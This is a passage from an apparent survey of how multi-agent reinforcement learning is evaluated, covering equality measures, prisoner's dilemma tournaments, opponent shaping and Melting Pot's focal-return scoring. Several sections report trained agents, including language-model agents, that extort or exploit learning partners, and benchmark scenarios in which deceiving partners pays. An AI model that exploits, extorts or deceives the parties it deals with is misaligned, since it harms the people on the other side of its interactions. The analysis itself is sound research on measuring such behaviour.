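Kim and Sycara built a version of Coins in which a higher total requires more inequality. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game, but 15 of every 16 coins are green on average. Suppose the agents collect all the coins, and the red agent takes its own coin plus some of the green ones. Each green coin it takes gives it 1 point and leaves the green agent 3 points worse off (the point it would have earned and the penalty of 2). For every 16 coins, the returns are then:

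| Green coins taken by the red agent | Green agent | Red agent | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 (on average) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.50 |

Among such divisions, the first row has the highest sum, the second the highest Nash welfare, and the third the highest minimum. A researcher who picks one of these measures also decides how much output to give up for a more equal division.

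Kim and Sycara's training method, FCGrad, aims at equal returns. Each agent estimates two gradients, which are the directions for changing its policy that would most quickly raise its own return ($g_{\text{ind}}$) and the group's average return ($g_{\text{col}}$). If the two don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted average of them. They conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning that a step along one would lower the other return. The agent then follows the gradient for whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would lower the other. An agent that earns less than the average therefore moves along

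$$g = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{g_{\text{ind}}\cdot g_{\text{col}}}{\lVert g_{\text{col}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{col}},$$

and an agent that earns more does the reverse. The paper proves that small steps of this kind lower neither return, and that the gap between the two returns shrinks to zero if conflicts keep recurring. The first proof considers a change to one agent's policy, though in a real run the others are learning too. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may stop recurring in practice.

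The FCGrad experiments compared the method with six others, using four random seeds for each. In the uneven Coins game, training on the collective return gave an equality index of 0.53, and FCGrad gave 0.99. The version of Clean Up in these experiments had four agents, two of which always started near the waste and two near the apples. When trained on the collective return, one agent became the main apple eater and another became a cleaner, and the equality index was 0.44. FCGrad raised the index to 0.78 with a similar average return. In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues had the highest equality index, 0.91, but their returns were low.

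### Two groups with identical scores

All of these measures treat the players as interchangeable, which is a problem when only one of them is being tested. For example, in a public goods game where three players give and one keeps, the returns could be (25, 15, 15, 15) or (15, 15, 15, 25), with the tested agent listed first. The measures score both results the same, even though the tested agent keeps in the first and gives in the second.

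| Measure | (25, 15, 15, 15) | (15, 15, 15, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 70 | 70 |
| Equality index | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Minimum return | 15 | 15 |
| Nash welfare | 17.04 | 17.04 |
| Focal return | 25 | 15 |
| Background return | 15 | 18.33 |

The tested agent exploits three givers in the first case, while in the second it gives and a background player exploits it. The first four measures are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the order of the returns. Economists call this property anonymity, and it is usually a virtue in a measure of social welfare, since a planner should not care which citizen is rich. Adding more anonymous measures to a benchmark doesn't help, because they can all be computed from the sorted list of returns, which is 25, 15, 15, 15 in both cases. A benchmark that tests agents among strangers therefore needs to report focal and background returns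 separately.

Anonymous measures are easier to defend when every player learns by the method under test, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues and of Kim and Sycara. Those experiments have no background players, so any inequality in the results comes from the method.

Counting actions can also supplement measures of return. Guo and colleagues gave each of their nine games a measure of behaviour, such as the number of river tiles cleaned in Clean Up or the number of apples left standing in Harvest. In Clean Up, agents at the best level of partial sharing achieved nearly twice the return of those under full sharing, but cleaned about as many tiles (107 and 110, respectively). The extra return therefore probably came from better harvesting or better timing. Counting such actions separately for each player also shows who did the work.

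### Taking turns or keeping fixed roles

How returns are divided among agents over many episodes also matters. In Escape Room, a game with five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same moment to open a door. Each puller loses 1 point, and each agent standing at the door gains 10. The best episode gives returns of 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1, a total of 17. If the agents take turns, each averages 3.4 points per episode, but if the same three always pull, they average −1 and the other two average 10. An anonymous measure applied to each episode separately gives the same value in both cases.

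Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, therefore averaged each agent's return over many episodes before comparing the agents. With $\bar R_i$ for these averages, they reported the collective return $\sum_i \bar R_i$, the lowest return $\min_i \bar R_i$, and a form of Nash welfare that can handle zero and negative returns:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+\max(\bar R_i + c,\,0)\right)\right)-1$$

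The constant $c$ was 5 in Escape Room and 0 in the other games. With perfect play in Escape Room, this gives 8.4 if the agents take turns equally and 6.96 if the roles are fixed.

The paper mainly addresses a practical obstacle to reward sharing, that agents outside a simulation can rarely see each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. For example, an agent that had learned that an apple is worth a point could infer that another agent gained a point by eating one. The researchers used these estimates in three kinds of social preference. Benevolent agents gain when the others do well on average, inequity-averse agents follow the model of Hughes and colleagues, and agents with a "social value orientation" weigh their own outcome and the others' in a fixed ratio. The researchers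 compared these agents with versions that saw the true rewards.

For selfish agents and the first two kinds, the results in Clean Up with five agents, averaged over eight training runs, were:

| Agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
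| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Of these, benevolent agents with true rewards collected the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. In the last row, each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The 95 per cent intervals for the two highest collective returns in the table overlap (1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93), so it is uncertain which group collected more. The difference in Nash welfare is far too large to be noise.

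The inequity-averse agents in the last row also counted the rewards that other agents could expect soon. Without this correction, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the same misjudgement held back the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, but did not test this directly.

With seven agents, a different method came first on each of the three scores. Benevolent agents with true rewards had the highest collective return (2,609), but two of the seven earned nothing. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards had the highest Nash welfare (199). Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards had the highest minimum return (116), but a collective return of only 1,069. The equality index, calculated from the published returns, is about 0.68, 0.71 and 0.93 for these three methods, respectively. The metric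 also affected which agents the researchers trained, because they chose settings such as the strength of each preference by their scores in trial runs. In Clean Up, at every group size they tried, the setting with the highest collective return in trial runs used true rewards, while the setting with the highest Nash welfare used estimated rewards.

In Escape Room, agents settled into fixed roles under every method that reliably opened the door. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of everyone's returns across episodes and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. For inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards, this raised the lowest return from −1 to 1.27 and Nash welfare from 6.96 to 7.50, but lowered the collective return from 17 to 13.08. The agents now shared the lever but did not coordinate their turns. Each pulled it on the first step with a probability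 of about 0.35, so exactly three did so only 18 per cent of the time. Giving the agents more accurate records of past returns did not restore the collective return, which suggests that they were willing to share the lever but had no way to coordinate.

Whether this counts as an improvement depends partly on the constant $c$. With $c = 20$ instead of 5, the fixed roles would score 22.8, and a group with a total of 13.08 could score at most 22.6, by dividing that total equally. As $c$ increases, this form of Nash welfare comes closer to ranking groups by their total.

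Comparing returns also assumes that a point means the same thing to everyone. In another Clean Up test, two of the five agents received 2 points per apple instead of 1. Under every method, they ate about as many apples as the rest and so earned about twice as much. If all five eat the same number of apples, the equality index is 0.83 rather than 1. Multiplying one player's rewards by a constant can also change which of two groups has the higher sum, but not which has the higher plain geometric mean, because it multiplies both groups' geometric means by the same factor.

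A group can have high Nash welfare even if its agents have no concern for others. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, Mohamed and colleagues included a control whose agents learned only from a rescaled version of their own reward. The control had the highest Nash welfare (42) and the highest minimum return (31) of all the methods. Benevolent agents with true rewards had more than twice the control's collective return (657 apples compared with 302), but one agent took about 560 of those apples, and the group's Nash welfare was 6.

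## Individual payoff

The agent that took most of the apples in Commons Harvest would top any ranking by individual return. Researchers use a single agent's payoff in several ways, and these can disagree with one another as sharply as they disagree with group measures. A tournament adds up the points that an agent earns over all its matches. A head-to-head comparison looks at the margin, which is the agent's points minus its opponent's. A test for a Nash equilibrium asks how much player $i$ could gain by changing its policy while everyone else's stays fixed:

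$$G_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} R_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - R_i(\pi)$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the other players. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium when $G_i$ is zero for every player.

### Two tit-for-tat players and a defector

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and see each other's past moves. With the payoffs from Melting Pot 2.0, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

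Suppose two tit-for-tat players and one player that always defects each play every other player once, for ten rounds. The tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout their match and earn 30 points each. The defector gets 5 points in its first round against each of them and 1 in each of the other nine, so it wins both its matches 14 to 9.

| Player | Total points | Total margin | Largest gain from deviating |
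|---|---|---|---|
| Each tit-for-tat player | 39 | −5 | 2 |
| Defector | 28 | +10 | 36 |

The defector wins every match it plays but finishes last on total points. In any round, a player gains 5 points on its partner if it alone defects, loses 5 if only the partner defects, and otherwise stays level. Its margin over a match is therefore five times the difference between its number of defections and its partner's, so ranking players by margin amounts to counting defections. A player that always defects can never finish behind its partner. Tit-for-tat answers every defection with one of its own, except a defection in the last round, so it finishes either level or 5 points behind.

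A player's rank by points depends on who else is playing. A single tit-for-tat player among $j$ defectors earns $9j$, while each defector earns $10j + 4$. With two tit-for-tat players, each of them earns $30 + 9j$ and each defector earns $18 + 10j$, so the tit-for-tat players score higher when there are at most eleven defectors.

The last column of the table shows that these three policies are not an equilibrium. A tit-for-tat player could gain 2 points by defecting against the other tit-for-tat player in the final round. The defector could raise its score in each match from 14 to 32 by cooperating until the final round. Three players that always defect do form an equilibrium, since a player that cooperates alone gets 0 for the round instead of 1, but they earn only 20 points each. A small $G_i$ means that a player would gain little by changing its policy, but every player can still score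 poorly.

Players lose the last-round incentive to defect if they don't know which round is last. Suppose another round follows with probability $\delta$. A player facing tit-for-tat can expect a total of $3/(1-\delta)$ from steady cooperation and $5/(1-\delta^2)$ from alternating between defection and cooperation. Steady cooperation is at least as good as alternating when $\delta \geq 2/3$, and at least as good as defecting in every round when $\delta \geq 1/2$.

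Nobody can search every possible policy in a game like Clean Up, so researchers test a few deviations. Guo and colleagues' comparison of cooperators' and defectors' earnings is one such test, with only two options.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked the programs by their average payoff. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63 entries and in which the players didn't know how long the matches would last. Axelrod thought it succeeded partly because it was "non-envious", meaning it wasn't designed to outscore its partner.

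Including matches between a strategy and its own copy favours reciprocal strategies. In the ten-round example, such a match would add 30 points for tit-for-tat and 10 for the defector, putting a lone tit-for-tat player ahead of a lone defector by 39 to 24. But when Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code running again for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), tit-for-tat came first with or without these matches.

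In 25,000 runs of the main version of the tournament, tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent, so another program could easily have won Axelrod's single run. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.88 points per round, close to the 3 that each of two steady cooperators gets. The other entries helped it, since the average program cooperated 75 per cent of the time and many entrants had designed theirs with the first tournament's result in mind.

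Tit-for-tat did worse in less friendly conditions. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of flipping, it finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They also held a tournament of 272 strategies, most of them newer, and eleven of the top sixteen came from automated training. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of training, carried out against more than 170 opponents. The new winners cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker strategies, which tit-for-tat cannot do. Tit-for-tat shows that an agent can lead on points without beating anyone, but when some players are exploitable, an agent gains by also taking advantage of them.

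### Southampton's sacrificial entries

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, organizers recreated the tournaments in 2004 and 2005 with two changes. Moves sometimes went wrong, and researchers could enter several programs. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 112 programs in four groups of 28. One of these programs won, beating the best program from any other entrant by 13 per cent.

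*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how a team of programs recognized and helped one another. The programs could not communicate outside the game, so each began every match with a prearranged sequence of seven moves. An error-correcting code let teammates recognize the sequence even if one move went wrong. Ordinary members then cooperated with one another and defected against strangers. When they met their team's leader, they kept cooperating while it defected, which gave the leader 5 points per round and themselves nothing. Against strangers, the winning leader played tit-for-tat.

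In a test with 18 competitors and a 1 in 10 chance of error per move, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points per round, while an ordinary tit-for-tat player averaged 2.10. The helpers raised the leader's score and also defected against its rivals, which lowered theirs.

The sacrifices worked because the organizers gave the win to the program with the highest total. In 2004 an entrant could submit as many programs as it liked, and the points its helpers gave up did not count against it. If the organizers had ranked entrants by the average over all their programs, a helper's sacrifice would have lowered the entrant's score, because a leader and a helper earn 5 points between them in a round where two cooperators earn 6. Recognition would still have been useful, because teammates that recognize each other can ignore accidental defections, whereas two tit-for-tat players retaliate and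 drift towards the score of random play. In the test above, the five team members averaged 2.35 even with the sacrifices, while the best outsider got 2.22.

Reciprocity still did well among programs that played for themselves. Slany and Kienreich, who also entered a team, submitted a version of tit-for-tat that detects and repairs cycles of retaliation. It ranked first or second among individual strategies in the leagues it entered in both years.

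### Independent learners

People designed most of the programs in these tournaments by hand. An agent that learns from its own payoff has to discover reciprocity, and the simplest learners often don't. Researchers call them independent learners because each treats the other agents as part of its environment and ignores that they are learning too. The selfish agents in Melting Pot are independent learners.

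Suppose an agent's partner cooperates with probability $q_C$ after the agent has cooperated and $q_D$ after it has defected. In the long run, the agent earns $3q_C$ per round by always cooperating and $1 + 4q_D$ by always defecting. Early in training, the partner's moves hardly depend on what the agent did, so both probabilities may be near 0.5. Defecting then earns 3 per round and cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents learn to defect before either learns to respond to the other, and once both defect, neither can earn more by changing its strategy alone.

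In richer games, how far agents learn to act on an incentive to defect depends on the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of independent learners in Gathering, where players collect apples for 1 point each. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the attacker. After 40 million steps, agents attacked often where apples regrew slowly or removal lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When the researchers matched aggressive policies with peaceful ones, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, so each player had an incentive to defect.

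Language models trained to maximize individual return have also learned to act selfishly. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, each to maximize its own return in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In all five runs the models ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent training drove models from several families towards greedy policies in a range of social dilemmas.

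### Learners that shape their partners

An agent can do better if it takes into account that its behaviour changes what its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method known as LOLA that builds this into the learning rule. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable parameters of the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the returns they produce. An independent learner changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, with $\theta_2$ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

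$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big),$$

which is its return after the partner has taken one learning step of size $\eta$. The partner's step depends on $\theta_1$, so the LOLA agent can choose its own policy partly for the effect on that step. If it raises $q_C$ and lowers $q_D$, cooperation becomes more profitable for the partner, which then learns to cooperate more. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat, although each cared only about its own return.

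The same reasoning can lead to extortion. Suppose an agent cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. The partner earns 1.8 per round by always cooperating, 1.7 by alternating and 1 by always defecting, so a partner that learns well will always cooperate. The agent then averages 3.8 per round, which is 0.8 more than under mutual cooperation, while its partner gets 1.2 less.

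LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this assumption "arrogant", because two LOLA agents each assume they can shape the other without being shaped in return. Later methods such as M-FOS and SHAPER drop the explicit model of the partner's learning rule. They train an agent over long series of episodes while its partner keeps updating, and reward the agent for its total return over the series.

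Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, their shaping agent ended with 3.96 points per round, while its partner, an independent learner, got 0.10. The partner could have got at least 1 by always defecting, but the shaper had steered its learning away from that. When the researchers changed the shaper's training reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, the partner's payoff rose to 2.86. Influencing a partner's learning can therefore lead to either exploitation or cooperation. Training the shaper on the sum of both payoffs would not have had the same effect, because an agent with that reward cooperates even with a partner that defects.

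*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) studies agents that adapt both within an episode, by reading the history of play, and between episodes. The researchers first trained agents against random fixed strategies, and these agents learned to identify the strategy they faced and respond in the most profitable way. New agents trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it. When two of these extortionists were then trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate, and both ended up cooperating.

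The same result appeared without the separate stages. Agents that spent half their episodes with another learner and half with random fixed strategies learned to cooperate, although each was rewarded only for its own payoff. Mutual defection returned when agents played only other learners or were told whom they were playing. If an agent doesn't need to adapt during an episode, its partner has no adaptation to influence. The evidence comes from one two-player game of 100 rounds, and it is uncertain whether larger groups would behave the same way.

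*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which points and margin give conflicting results. Its method, DUOS, learns the rule by which an agent updates its policy, and the resulting agent needs no access to its opponent's policy or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had the highest average points of nine entrants but lost six of its eight match-ups. In a stag hunt, it won every match-up but came fifth of seven on points, because a player can pull ahead in that game only by foraging while its partner hunts, and both would earn more by hunting together.

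Against an independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16 per cent of rounds while the learner cooperated in 93 per cent, so DUOS outscored it by about 3.8 points per round. But two copies of DUOS almost always cooperated with each other. Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the pair's average return whenever they met in training, so their cooperation doesn't come from individual payoff alone.

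### Serving one party and taking from another

Someone who sends an agent to negotiate or trade on their behalf wants to know how much it will earn, which is what individual payoff measures. Individual payoff also penalizes an agent for being exploited, which collective return may not do. Over ten rounds with a constant defector, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 and tit-for-tat earns 9. But the collective return is 50 with the cooperator and 23 with tit-for-tat, so a researcher using that metric would prefer the cooperator.

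An agent can cooperate and still resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to language models. The resulting agents cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and resisted even agents trained to exploit them. Such an agent can earn a higher individual score than agents that always defect or always cooperate, if enough of its partners reciprocate.

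Individual payoff counts a point taken from a partner the same as a point the two produced together. The language model that earned 3.96 and left its partner 0.10 therefore scores higher than an agent that earns 3 through mutual cooperation. A person who uses the agent may be satisfied with that, but a developer whose agents serve people on both sides of a deal has no reason to be. Also reporting the margin between the two payoffs would reveal the imbalance, but rewarding a high margin would make the problem worse.

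Partners can sometimes make exploitation unprofitable. In the game of Chicken, a player who does not yield earns 4 points per round if the partner yields, more than the 3 each that two yielding players get. If neither yields, they crash and get 0 each. SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against independent learners, did not yield in Lee and colleagues' tournament. They had the two lowest scores when playing copies of themselves, and M-FOS also came last against the other entrants.

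## Focal return against fixed background agents

M-FOS trained only against independent learners and did badly with other kinds of partners. Melting Pot tests for this weakness by placing trained agents among players they have not encountered before.

### From training to score

In Melting Pot, a substrate is a game's map, objects and rules, without any players. A scenario adds background players to a substrate. A learning algorithm has unlimited access to the substrate during training but no access to the scenarios. Leibo and colleagues put almost no other limits on training. Agents may even see one another's observations and rewards while they learn, but not during the test. In the 2021 benchmark runs, each substrate had one agent per player slot, and these agents trained together for a billion steps.

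Training produces a population $f$, which is a probability distribution over policies. In the benchmark runs, $f$ simply picks one of the trained agents at random. The tester fills each focal seat with a separate draw from $f$ and each remaining seat with a draw from the background population $g$. The agents' training is over by then, so they can adapt only by responding to what they see during the episode. The score is the focal return, averaged over these draws:

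$$F(f, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m \sim f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{m+1},\dots,\pi_N \sim g}\big[R_i(\pi)\big]$$

Because the draws are independent, a population with a fixed division of labour does badly. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up until two of them always clean and five always eat. All seven are present in every training episode, so the river stays clean. In a test with four focal players and three free riders, the number of cleaners varies by chance. The chance of drawing none is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26 per cent, and no apples grow in those episodes. Agapiou and colleagues describe four cleaners as a good solution in that scenario, but the chance of drawing four is below 1 per cent.

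Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty. Agents can still divide the work, but only during the episode, by watching what others do and taking on whatever is missing. This requirement suits the car manufacturer in their example, which cannot know which cars will meet on which road. It is much less suitable for a company that always deploys the same team, because that company could send exactly two cleaners every time. Melting Pot 2.0 relaxed the rule slightly by letting games assign roles and populations supply different policies for each role, but the penalty still applies to roles that agents invent for themselves.

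### Visitors, residents and copies

In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and scenarios usually test whether a newcomer can work out the local convention and follow it. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal players join four background players that all switch between eating and cleaning every 200 steps, starting with eating. A visitor that gives up on its partners after seeing them eat will never benefit from their cleaning. The better policy is to clean while they eat and eat while they clean.

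Resident mode puts a few strangers among a focal majority and tests whether the cooperation the focal agents learned with one another survives. In Territory: Rooms, players earn reward from the areas they have claimed, and the map has an obvious peaceful division. One scenario adds a single aggressive stranger to eight residents. A population that has learned to share the map but has forgotten how to defend itself will do worse there than one that can do both. Some scenarios in the 2021 edition split the seats evenly between focal and background agents.

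In the universalization test, the tester draws a single policy from $f$ and copies it into every seat. With the seven Clean Up agents above, this gives a group of seven eaters five times out of seven and a group of seven cleaners otherwise, and both groups do badly. The 2021 results show a clear example in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players have to keep two reaction cycles running. Agents trained with the OPRE algorithm earned 238 each in self-play and between 139 and 178 in the scenarios with strangers, but only 1.5 when copies of a single policy filled every seat.

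A researcher could run the universalization test during training, since it needs no unseen partners. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to diagnose problems and note that it would stop measuring generalization if agents trained on it. The scenarios for Clean Up in Melting Pot 2.0 no longer include it.

### How designers build background agents

A designer first describes the behaviour a background agent should have, such as "always cooperates", and then trains the agent with an artificial reward for that behaviour. Melting Pot's games record events, such as one player hitting another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach rewards to any of them. This makes the task easier for a background agent than for a focal one, which has to learn from the image on its screen and the game's real reward.

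Some behaviours are too complicated for a single reward. For these, the designer trains one network to pursue several simple goals, switching between them at random during training, and then writes a short program that selects the goal based on events in the game. One example is the Clean Up agents that clean only when others do.

Designers can also produce behaviour that no agent has learned from the game itself. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to guard the two entrances to an orchard and trust each other not to overharvest it. Existing learners could not do this reliably, so Leibo and colleagues penalized agents in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each orchard. The agents learned to guard one entrance and harvest one half. They behave like trustworthy partners, although they only learned to avoid crossing the line. In the cooking games of Melting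 Pot 2.0, the less skilled partners are copies of the skilled ones from earlier in training.

The last step is quality control, in which the designer runs each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents, both familiar and unfamiliar, and rejects any that doesn't do what it was rewarded for. This checks how the background agent behaves, but not which behaviour earns a focal player a high return against it.

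### Which conduct pays

As in the public goods example, the choice of partners largely determines which behaviour earns a high focal return. The 2021 scenarios for Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, all with eight players, show how much the best policy changes within one game:

| Background players | Focal players | What the designers expected to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate unconditionally | 1 | Defecting |
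| Cooperate unconditionally | 6 | Defecting against the two strangers only |
| Defect | 6 | Avoiding the strangers and cooperating with one another |
| Seek out cooperators to interact with | 4 | Appearing to be defectors, so that the strangers keep away |
| Defect for good after two defections against them | 1 | Cooperating until near the end, then defecting |
| Defect for good after one defection against them | 1 | The same |

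The highest-scoring agent exploits its partners in the first row and deceives them in the fourth. A population of agents that always cooperate would lose points in both. The last two rows are meant to reward cooperation, but even there the designers expected the best agent to betray its partners once they no longer had time to respond.

The published returns suggest that these retaliating agents didn't deter defection. A3C, a selfish baseline agent, earned 7.1 in self-play, far below the roughly 20 that cooperating groups earned, so it had probably learned to defect. Yet it earned 52.3 among the partners that forgive one defection and 32.9 among those that forgive none, compared with 30.9 among unconditional cooperators. A likely explanation is that a visitor can exploit each of its seven partners once or twice before that partner retaliates. With the 2021 payoff of 4 for defecting against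 a cooperator, it could take up to $7 \times 2 \times 4 = 56$ points from the more forgiving partners before all of them retaliated, and 28 from the others. Retaliation may therefore start too late to matter in a 1,000-step episode.

Because a background agent's label isn't enough to tell whether a scenario rewards cooperation, a researcher would have to test a consistent cooperator and a consistent defector as the focal agent and compare their returns.

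### The zero-sum argument

Agapiou and colleagues ruled out collective return as the metric for the whole suite because it is always zero in zero-sum games. In Running with Scissors in the Matrix, a two-player spatial version of rock-paper-scissors, collective return is the same whether the focal agent wins or loses, while focal return is higher when it wins.

This is a good reason not to use collective return as the only metric for every game, but it is no reason to avoid collective return in mixed-motive games, where the total varies. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) counts 37 of 50 Melting Pot environments as non-zero-sum. A benchmark could report focal return everywhere and add collective return for those 37. Leibo and colleagues already reported the background players' returns selectively. They left out the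 zero-sum games, and also the resident scenarios, which have few background players to average over.

When focal players fill every seat, as in self-play or a universalization test, focal return equals the group's per-capita return. This is zero in any zero-sum game, so focal return, like collective return, cannot measure how well the agents play.

The benchmark's purpose is a stronger argument for focal return. Leibo and colleagues wanted to compare learning algorithms by how well their agents perform with unfamiliar players. If one focal agent joins seven background players, seven of the eight returns in the collective total belong to agents that nobody is testing, and random variation in those returns makes it harder to tell two algorithms apart. But those seven returns would also reflect any harm the focal agent does to the background players, so whether to leave them out depends on whether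 the researcher wants to measure the agent's own performance or its effect on others.

### Random agents and exploiters as a scale

Raw returns from different scenarios are hard to compare, since 20 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Melting Pot therefore rescales them. For each scenario, with $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$ as the lowest and highest focal returns among all the agents compared, the performance score is

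$$s = \frac{F - F_{\min}}{F_{\max} - F_{\min}}.$$

Two agents are supposed to mark the ends of this scale. A random agent, which picks every action with equal probability, gives a rough lower bound. An "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario and learns from its own return, gives a rough upper bound. The agents under test are not allowed to train on that scenario.

In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. They fixed five of these, all in a version of Running with Scissors, by training the exploiter with a different algorithm. Clean Up scenario 1, with four focal players and three free riders, is among the other 11. The exploiter fails there because its four players each learn from their own return and leave the cleaning to one another, although cleaning would raise their average return. Leibo and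 colleagues saw such failures in 2021 and suggested training exploiters that share reward within the focal group.

When the exploiter fails, the best of the tested agents sets the top of the scale and so scores 1, even if it performs poorly. In the 2021 figures for Clean Up, for example, the exploiter earned 0 in scenario 1, and the best baseline agent scored 1 with 28.4 apples per focal player. The same agent earned 354.5 in scenario 0, where background players do the cleaning, but its score there was much lower because the exploiter earned 722.6.

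Exploiters can also fail because the background agents are too strong to learn against from scratch. In one scenario of the team game King of the Hill, the exploiter lost almost every point available and scored −991, while an agent trained in self-play scored 628. Self-play makes learning easier because an agent's opponents start out as unskilled as the agent and improve at the same pace.

In Coins, the random agent's return, which sets the bottom of the scale, is very negative, while agents that take every coin regardless of colour end up near zero. If, hypothetically, the random agent earned −100 and the best agent earned 20, an agent that earned 0 would score 0.83. Every baseline agent in Coins got a high score for this reason, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched them play, none had learned to cooperate.

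In Scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking, a focal player joins background agents that already cook well. The random agent did better than all the others because it stayed out of the cooks' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. The 2021 version had a similar result. In a kitchen divided by a counter, a random focal player earned 199, while one trained with V-MPO, the best algorithm overall that year, earned 125. A random agent can hardly cook, so nearly all of its 199 must have come from its partners' work. Focal return therefore reflects the value of what the background players do, even though it excludes their rewards.

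### Averages and Elo ratings

A benchmark score combines several averages, and each one discards information. The first, taken over the focal players, hides inequality among them. In Commons Harvest: Closed, a few players can take over the orchard rooms and keep everyone else out. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents might do equally well by taking turns, with much less inequality, but that this would not raise their focal return.

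The next averages are over scenarios and substrates, so they depend on which games the designers included. Melting Pot 2.0 has seven kitchens for Collaborative Cooking, and if every substrate has equal weight, an agent that cannot cook is marked down seven times. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that any ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes, and describe their own evaluation as simple. The ranking of the three baseline algorithms also changed between the two editions, probably because two of them gained a component that only V-MPO had used before.

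Leibo and colleagues also reported Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player has a rating, and the expected result of a match depends on the difference between the two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76 per cent of the time. These ratings depend on how often one agent beats another, not on the margin, so stretching a scenario's scale, as in Coins, does not affect them. Ignoring margins also discards information, since an agent that is slightly better in six scenarios and disastrous in a seventh still counts as winning six out of seven. Leibo and colleagues calculated separate ratings for the competitive games and the rest.

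A single rating also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Social games often violate this assumption, as rock-paper-scissors does. *Beyond the high score* makes this criticism of Elo and similar systems, and discusses alternatives based on Nash equilibria. These alternatives give no extra weight to redundant copies of a task, but they take much more computation. The paper itself proposes replacing the single score with a profile that estimates separate abilities, such as reciprocity and following conventions, from the scenarios that require them.

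### What later work kept and changed

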